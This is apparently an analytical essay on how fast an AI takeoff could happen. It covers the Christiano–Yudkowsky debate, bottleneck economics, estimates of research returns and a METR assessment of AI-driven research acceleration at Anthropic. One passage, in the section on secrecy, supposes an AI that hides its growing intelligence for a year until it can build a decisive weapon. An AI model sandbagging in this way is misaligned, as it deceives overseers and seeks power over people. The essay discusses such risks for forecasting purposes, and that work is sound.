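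Astral Codex Ten roughly scales the 500 million years since the first complex animals to the history of AI since 1955, which makes the seven million years from chimpanzee level to human level equivalent to about one year. An AI that made that progress in a year would probably cause a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. The comparison is very forced, as its author says, but it shows how both sides could be right about the apes, since the intermediate stages could exist and still be too short to matter.

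### Returns on thinking

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to get beyond analogies by asking how much extra ability a given investment in intelligence produces. He describes three possibilities. In a "fizzle", each improvement needs exponentially more work, so gains soon run out and AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann isn't worth building. In a "combustion", AI starts as a small part of the world's research effort and speeds up growth gradually, a view he attributes roughly to Hanson. In an "explosion", an AI gets large returns from improving itself and can quickly reinvest them.

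Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence against the fizzle. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not become exponentially harder to improve. People then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both, so he expects its progress to be much faster than ours. He calls this version of the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" but says a fuller analysis leads to about the same conclusion.

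Astral Codex Ten quotes a related argument about Moore's law, that if chip power doubles every 18 months with human designers, there's no reason to expect the same pace from designers who think a million times as fast. Eighteen months divided by a million is 47 seconds, but factories and experiments would keep the real doubling time far longer.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI progress will continue at a human pace. They give less reason to doubt that weaker versions will come first, because weaker versions of *Homo sapiens*, such as *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, also came first. Christiano agrees that AI will speed up its own development, but argues that an AI that is mediocre at this will come before one that is great at it, and will already be speeding up research. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires the mediocre stage to be short.

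### Weak AI that stays out of the economy

Even if somebody builds valuable weak AI, it can't transform the world unless people are allowed to use it. Yudkowsky argues that regulation already limits most of the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years, and one that can build houses doesn't help where building them is illegal. He has suggested that AI might destroy the world before most people can buy a self-driving car. The strongest AI would not need permission, so the economy could go straight from ordinary growth to catastrophe.

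Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build more factories, solar panels, robots and data centres. He also expected the time needed to deploy AI to fall gradually, with a stage between today's slow rollouts and a superintelligence's very fast ones. But he conceded that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people spent years unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then abruptly changed their minds.

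The adoption objection has since gained support from economists who don't share Yudkowsky's fears. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and that 4 or 5 per cent is more reasonable. At those rates, world output takes 14 to 18 years to double. If they are right and superintelligence arrives within those 10 to 15 years, it will arrive without the four-year doubling that Christiano predicted, even though weaker AI came first.

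Secrecy could have a similar effect. If a laboratory used its best system only for its own research, it would see steady progress, while outsiders would see nothing until a sudden announcement. Christiano acknowledged that large private projects can create this appearance, but thought such cases were becoming rarer. Keeping a valuable system secret means losing sales, which is a strong reason to release it until the system earns its owner more by improving the next one than it would from customers. An AI might also conceal its own abilities. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months. It expects to be able to build a decisive weapon at 800, so it pretends to be less capable for a year.

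### The 2021 exchange and its one bet

In their 2021 debate, Christiano made more specific predictions than Yudkowsky. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before any AI takeover. He guessed that Codex, OpenAI's coding model at the time, would quickly bring in something under $10 million a year, and that this income would then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if such models stagnated for five years, or if they improved sharply within two and most programmers adopted them. His confident predictions were about what happens after AI becomes much more capable.

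This made it hard for Christiano and Yudkowsky to find a bet. Christiano suggested betting that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before the end of the world. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if clearly caused by AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario, but he could win that bet only if the world ended first. Yudkowsky also named events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including a $10 trillion training run and a four-year doubling of world output. Christiano didn't expect anyone to spend that much on training a single model until after the main danger had passed.

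Christiano and Yudkowsky found one disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16 per cent. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). According to a comment on his post, Christiano confirmed the result.

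Yudkowsky's probability was about twice as high as Christiano's, so if the bet is a fair test of their views, the outcome should double the odds of Yudkowsky's view relative to Christiano's. Christiano had said that losing would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he also said that the bet had little to do with continuity, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had been working on automated proofs. A jump there would therefore not contradict his claim about crowded fields.

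Progress was less abrupt than the bet suggests. AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, as Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) notes. The five problems that the 2025 models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. The medal was therefore better evidence that Christiano had underestimated the pace of progress than that he was wrong about weaker versions coming first.

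Much of what has happened since fits the same pattern. Useful coding assistants came before AI that could replace researchers, as Christiano expected. But the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown much faster than the annual doubling he had guessed for Codex. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts all expected slower progress than occurred in the 18 months before he wrote. His own extrapolations of the trend were also too low.

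None of this refutes Yudkowsky, who had said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became a big business without becoming dangerous for another ten years. Christiano deserves more credit for the years since 2021 because his prediction was narrower and turned out broadly right. They mainly disagree about a later stage, and whether AI will have several years to transform the economy.

### Christiano's view in November 2026

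Christiano now thinks that stage could be very close. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes a severe risk of AI takeover "over the next 6-12 months". He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He puts the chance of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1, and significantly above 10 if developers proceed at full speed without precautions. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms now. He argues that they should be able to protect their models and research secrets from theft before they continue.

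In early 2022 he gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would transform the world by 2040. He now gives a higher probability to superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, by late 2027. Others also brought their dates forward after the testing organisation METR reported on the pace of research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should move earlier but worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many of them had failed to respond to earlier evidence.

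His expectations about speed have changed less than the dates suggest. In 2021 he already imagined AI doubling the pace of AI research, then doubling it again after perhaps six months, and again after three. He guessed that once AI contributed as much as people did, its impact would take about a year to double, not weeks. He always expected a rapid ending, but he expected the economy to change a great deal first. He agreed in 2021 that any AI able to end the world would belong to a kind of technology already earning trillions of dollars a year. Even if the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic grow 4.7-fold in the next year, as they did in 2025, they will reach only about $500 billion a year in late 2027.

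Superintelligence within a year would therefore contradict part of his original argument. It could still be followed by a takeoff that narrowly counts as slow on his economic test. Suppose it arrives in late 2027 and the first one-year doubling of world output begins two years later. To pass the test, output would have to double over the four years before that, which would require growth of about 37 per cent a year in 2028 and 2029 after two years at 3 per cent. If AI took over within the next 12 months, events would follow the order that Yudkowsky predicted, with ordinary growth until very near the end.

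Christiano has not made a comparable change on continuity. When he says in the interview that there is very little chance of a transition "that looks smooth", he is talking about how well society will cope, not conceding Yudkowsky's point. He has just said that people will probably need to slow the process down. His main short-term worry, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that AI is doing more and more of the work of AI development, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of the research. That process does not require a secret approach or a sudden threshold. Mowshowitz remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016.

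## Bottlenecks that hold the whole process back

How much AI can speed up its own development depends heavily on the share of the work that it doesn't do. Amdahl's law, which the American computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives the size of the effect. If a fraction f of a job runs s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job runs

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI takes over 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it runs ten times as fast. If AI is only 20 times as fast as people, its part takes 4.5 days and the whole project 14.5, which is 6.9 times as fast. The human work was a tenth of the project and is now more than two-thirds of it.

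| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 20 times as fast | If AI is 1,000 times as fast | If AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 17 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,000 | no limit |

A company that has automated 90 per cent of its research gains little from making its AI 50 times faster, while one that has automated all of it gets the full benefit. With the faster AI, automating the last 1 per cent of the work raises the overall speed-up from 91 times to 1,000 times. Amdahl's law therefore supports the case for a gradual takeoff only while humans still do some of the work. If companies automate the last tasks one by one over several years, research speeds up in steps that outsiders can follow, but if they automate those tasks all at once, the remaining human work will have hidden the AI's speed until just before full automation.

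*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same reasoning to the parts of an AI system. Suppose two algorithms each account for half of a model's computation, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that one 100 times as efficient cuts the total computation by slightly less than half, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already gets half the possible work out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. The paper predicts "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stops accelerating. AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs.

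### Researchers and computing power

Even if AI did all the thinking in AI research, progress would still require experiments that take compute, because researchers mostly find out what works by trying it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but concludes that the objection is unconvincing. AI workers also run on chips, so they compete for compute with the experiments they design. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

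Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to compute, and companies respond by using about 5 per cent more compute per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. Below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the other. Above 1, they are substitutes. A standard formula for research output Y, with compute K and labour L, is

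Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The coefficients of ½ give the inputs equal weight. Suppose K, L and Y all equal 1 today, and L grows without limit while K stays fixed. If the elasticity σ is below 1, Y approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Unlimited labour therefore only doubles research output when σ is 0.5, and raises it sixteenfold when σ is 0.8.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
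|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labour, an elasticity of 0.8 gives nearly the same output as an elasticity of 1. With a million times the labour, the outputs differ by a factor of about 70. It is therefore hard to estimate the upper limit from today's small speed-ups.

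The ceilings also depend on the weights in the formula. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute made up the other two-thirds and were weighted accordingly, the ceiling would fall from 2 to 1.5 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 16 to about 5 at an elasticity of 0.8.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is below 1, fixed compute limits the research that any number of AI workers can do. Growth then can't keep accelerating unless each advance makes the next one easier. But if advances did that, human researchers would have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The limit could still be high enough for a fast takeoff.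 At sixteen times today's pace, a year's research would take about three weeks, at least until new ideas became harder to find.

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. They collected wages, headcounts, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. They used these to estimate how compute per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute. Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean AI labour could easily replace compute. Their second gives −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more labour would add nothing without more compute.

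The two models disagree because they measure the scarce input differently. The first measures raw compute, which became far cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of their research spending fell, as one would expect if compute can replace people. The second measures how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. If small experiments reliably predict results in large AI models, the first model is closer to the truth.

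The data aren't good enough to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also fragile, dropping to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices another way. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the drop takes the estimate from above 1 to below it, and 0.89 with equal weights implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace.

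A simple calculation counts against very low elasticities in the first model. Suppose each researcher now has 100 times as much compute as before, and the elasticity is 0.5 with equal weights today. The formula then implies that doubling the number of researchers in the earlier period would have raised output by only half a per cent. Companies were competing to hire researchers at the time, so they evidently expected a larger effect. The second model avoids this problem because the compute that research needs grows along with the AI models.

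*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the findings inconclusive. As an easy next step, it proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### More tasks, done more cheaply

Tadepalli leaves out experiments and asks when AI labour can replace human labour. His October 2026 model has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research it does per unit of compute on those tasks. In the long run, whichever of the two improves more slowly determines the pace of research.

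If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the speed of the whole process, as in Amdahl's law. With 90 per cent of tasks automated and tasks needed in fixed proportions, research can speed up tenfold at most. The limit is higher if plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. At the same level of automation, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, Tadepalli's central value, his formula gives a maximum speedup of about 370-fold.

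If AI becomes more capable but no more efficient, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks. A company with enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers can still run only 1,000 after its AI learns a hundred new kinds of task. Efficiency gains work like population growth because they let the same chips run more workers.

Both conditions use the λ and β of Jones's equation, which stand for duplicated effort and for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that a 1 per cent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. The two returns are

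efficiency: λη/β, and capability: λμ/((1 − σ)β),

where σ is now the elasticity between research tasks. Progress accelerates in the long run only if both are above 1.

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of research staff's (about 2.4-fold). The result is 1.07, barely enough. For capability, he combines METR's time horizons (the length of task that AI agents complete half the time) with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. After removing the progress that came from more compute, he gets 3.45. Even if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, the same inputs would give about 1.35.

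He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He warns against reading 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. The firmer result is that returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80 per cent of the simulations.

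The capability figures also suggest that the share of work left to people could shrink quickly. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace the human share would fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent in about eleven months. With the least favourable spread of task lengths in his range, it would take a little over two years. METR's tasks are software and research problems with clear goals, so the messier parts of real research could take longer to automate.

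His efficiency estimate is less certain. The 2.4-fold growth in the denominator counts only people, but companies were also adding compute. If total research inputs tripled each year, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. The numerator is even more uncertain, because the published estimates Tadepalli uses range from 9 per cent growth a year to more than threefold growth. Learning the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome in his model, more than learning everything else combined.

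The 9 per cent figure comes from work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that most efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. Such improvements help large models much more than small ones, so companies would gain less from them if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company triples its training compute in a year, and its new algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones, but only 2.5 times as efficient when tested at the old scale. He expects the real error to be smaller, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and compute grows less in that time.

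But even a modest correction matters when the return is this close to the threshold of 1. The correction in his example reduces the logarithm of the gain by about a quarter, which would turn a return of 1.2 into 0.9. The example shows why he wants AI companies to publish the comparison, though it doesn't show that the true return is below 1, because his numbers are made up.

Tadepalli's model leaves out factors that could make takeoff slower or faster. A shortage of compute for experiments could stop an explosion even if both his conditions held. In the faster direction, the model never reaches full automation, and it represents AI with better research judgement than any person as only a gain in efficiency.

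### Chips, electricity and trials

More chips would relieve the shortage of compute, but people have to build the factories, data centres and power stations first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to plan and build. When a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and the returns are uncertain, investors will also prefer to expand in stages, selling products from one stage before paying for the next. This slowdown isn't obvious in the stock of AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to a 2026 estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Five more years at that rate would multiply the stock nearly 400 times. Sustaining that growth would require chips that use far less electricity per calculation, or power companies that build faster than they ever have.

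Slow construction makes a takeoff more gradual only if rapid AI progress requires building new physical infrastructure. If software improvements alone can produce an intelligence explosion, AI might become vastly more capable before the next chip factory opens. Otherwise, the feedback loop has to run through mines, factories and building sites, as in the slow view that Cotra describes, and people will have warning before the takeoff happens.

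Many fields outside AI also have slow steps. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, with three years in the laboratory and seven in trials. AI that did the laboratory work in a day would bring the drug to patients only 1.4 times as fast. But many drugs can be in trials at the same time. If AI produced 100 times as many good candidates in 2030, and hospitals could test them all, they would all reach patients in 2037. A fixed delay postpones the first results but doesn't necessarily limit how many follow, so a field could look unchanged for years and then change abruptly.

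The economist William Baumol described how work that doesn't speed up grows more expensive relative to work that does. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more goods in an hour. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or nobody would become a musician, so concert prices rise relative to the prices of manufactured goods. Over time, the work that hasn't sped up accounts for a growing share of spending.

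Suppose half of all spending in an economy goes on things AI can produce faster, such as software and legal documents, and half on things it can't, such as nursing and house-building. People always want the two in the same proportions. If AI makes the first half ten times as productive, total output rises by 82 per cent, and the second half then accounts for 91 per cent of costs. A further tenfold gain adds only 9 per cent to output. Output never quite doubles, however good the AI becomes, unless nursing and building also become more productive.

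This is the best economic reason to doubt that brilliant software would quickly lead to explosive growth. It limits what earlier sections called impact takeoff, but doesn't settle how fast capabilities improve inside a laboratory. The limit also lasts only as long as the slow half stays slow. Robots that could nurse and build would move that work into the fast half, and people might change what they buy as some things became almost free.

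### Cheaper experiments and ways round scarce inputs

Those who expect a fast takeoff argue that experiments are less scarce than compute. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. A critic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. But Forethought notes that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though training runs grew faster than the supply of compute, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

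Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and expects superintelligence by 2030. He compares AI research with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, but has shown little sign that it can pose deep new questions. He thinks the same skills will be more useful to AI companies, which mostly want a method that works, than to mathematicians, who want theories and understanding. As an example, he reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

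His comparison leaves out the resources needed to test an idea. A computer can check a proof without training anything, but testing a new training method requires a training run. The transformer is also an awkward example for him, because Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) lists it among the breakthroughs whose benefits appear only at large scale. A large number of AI researchers with small experiment budgets might have had the idea in 2015 and seen little reason to pursue it.

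In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become central to its own development, but with enough friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together, and a model that scores better is often no more useful to its users. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

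Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses a similar challenge from Cindy Wu, who argued that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game. He answers that good measures of general ability exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI that knows only what people had written by 1700 can work out general relativity. He adds that methods developed for narrow purposes tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

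That is a fair reply to the claim that nobody can measure general progress. It's a weaker reply to Lambert, because an agent still has to improve many such measures at once without making others worse. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also allows for the outcome that worries Patel's critics, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms while the abilities that matter to most businesses improve more slowly, perhaps for lack of data.

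Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, than better designs did. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do that work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so AI that can replace them could do it too. The study doesn't cover the private data that companies buy from doctors, lawyers and other specialists for later stages of training, where a shortage of experts could still matter.

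### Large gains before the ceiling

Forethought also objects to borrowing elasticities from other industries. Those estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, so applying them to a millionfold change is a large extrapolation. They also measure the effect of adding workers, rather than of making workers smarter or faster. Finally, elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, once firms have reorganised around the plentiful input, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise a laboratory in weeks.

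Forethought therefore expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling on progress at no less than 32 times today's pace. Compute would then hold back only the later stages. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress alone would, within a year, match the effect of 100,000 times as much training compute.

Patel's own forecast shows how much the elasticity matters. He imagines automated research making as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. That progress took about six years, and more compute supplied a large part of it. If better software supplied half, software alone would have to advance about twelve times as fast to match the full gain in one year on fixed chips. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.9, that would take about 375 times as much research labour as today. At 0.8 it would take more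 than 30,000 times as much, and at 0.7 no amount would be enough. These figures ignore the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would raise them, and the chips that companies would add during the year, which would lower them.

The disagreement over probabilities is narrower than it may appear from these figures. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, although he doesn't expect full automation until about 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Both think even 20 per cent is high enough for governments to need a plan.

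## How much AI speeds up AI research

Forecasts as far apart as Erdil's and Kokotajlo's are both possible partly because nobody knows r, the returns to research, very precisely. Erdil helped produce some of the best-known estimates. The quick way to estimate r, which Tadepalli also used, is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that this method overstates the returns in computer chess, probably by a lot, and they instead fit statistical models to data on five kinds of software.

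| Software | Estimate of r (ranges are 90 per cent intervals) |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.825 |
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little practice a program needs) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (which test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (which finds the best plan within fixed limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Chess has the best data, and its r is below 1, so fully automated chess research would slow down over time. Of the five, none of which is a language model, only SAT solvers have a range for r that lies entirely above 1.

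Later work has still relied on these figures. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, uses a typical value of 1.25 for software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue from the evidence on returns that AI could overcome diminishing returns and improve itself ever faster without extra chips. They also suggest possible ways around two other obstacles, the months it takes to train a model from scratch and the cost of experiments. For instance, a developer could keep improving a model it has already trained.

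Newer estimates cover AI research alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses figures that Ho and Whitfill derived for three branches of the field. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 per cent intervals start well below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38.

Compute and research effort grew together, which weakens all these estimates. Suppose the number of researchers doubles, their compute quadruples, and software becomes four times as efficient. If the researchers caused the whole gain, one doubling of effort produced two doublings of efficiency, and r is 2. But if each doubling of compute helped as much as a doubling of staff, it took three doublings of input to produce those two. Doubling the staff again on the same chips would then bring only two-thirds of a doubling in efficiency, so a loop that looked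 explosive would fade. Chan and colleagues accept that this pushes estimates of r upwards, but they point to omissions that push them downwards, such as improvements made after a model's first stage of training.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each branch. A narrow definition of the branch leaves out neighbouring fields that contributed ideas, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing, so the estimate of r is wrong unless all these groups grew at the same rate. The problem is even more basic in data on the whole economy, where Erdil and colleagues found remarkably little statistical evidence that research effort, as usually measured, affects productivity at all.

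### From r to a takeoff

Chan and colleagues use their central estimates to calculate how quickly progress would speed up after full automation. Across the three branches, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

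That λ is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done, but λ is at most 1 in Jones's equation. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17. With a λ of 0.6, it takes about three years. So even with a reliable figure for r, the speed of the takeoff would be uncertain by a factor of two.

But the calculation also starts from today's pace, and a fully automated laboratory would probably start much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day, so this is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. Running that many would leave OpenAI no capacity to serve customers, and their experiments would require chips too.

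Davidson's 2023 model starts from AI that can do 20 per cent of economic tasks, and lets spending on chips rise and hardware improve. Its central estimate was that full automation would follow in about three years. Several later models hold the stock of chips fixed and focus on software progress after full automation, when takeoff could be fastest. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, also models "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. In 2023, modellers mostly had to guess how much AI would help researchers before full automation. They can now compare their guesses with measurements from inside an AI company.

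### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurements come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

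METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests the figure may be lower because earlier scores understated the ability of Anthropic's models, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

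The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer internal models make that argument hard to maintain, and adding recent models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

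METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life" in this area.

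Readers outside the company have to take much of this on trust. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR had planned to check how the company divides its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check halfway through. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down its offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

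An outsider can therefore form a view about the benchmark trend, but can hardly judge the 80 per cent, which matters more for takeoff. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that reasoning models, rather than coding agents, may explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025. Reasoning models learn by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. When OpenAI introduced them in 2024, its models also began improving about twice as fast, and nobody credited coding agents for that because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, so perhaps the company got the same benefit later.

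This would explain why the speed-up shrinks when METR includes everyone's models, and it fits METR's view that something besides AI contributed at first. It explains the current pace less well, because METR attributes that pace mainly to AI after seeing data that nostalgebraist could not see. Anthropic redacted most of that data, so the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

### Why more code is not more progress

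In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code is easier to write, people write code that wouldn't have been worth the effort before. By Amdahl's law, doing half of an engineer's work eight times as fast makes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast.

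AI progress can speed up much less than researchers' productivity. Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive in every part of their work. If compute for experiments matters as much as labour, software research speeds up by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. If half of AI progress used to come from bigger training runs, and those keep growing as before, overall progress is about 2.1 times as fast.

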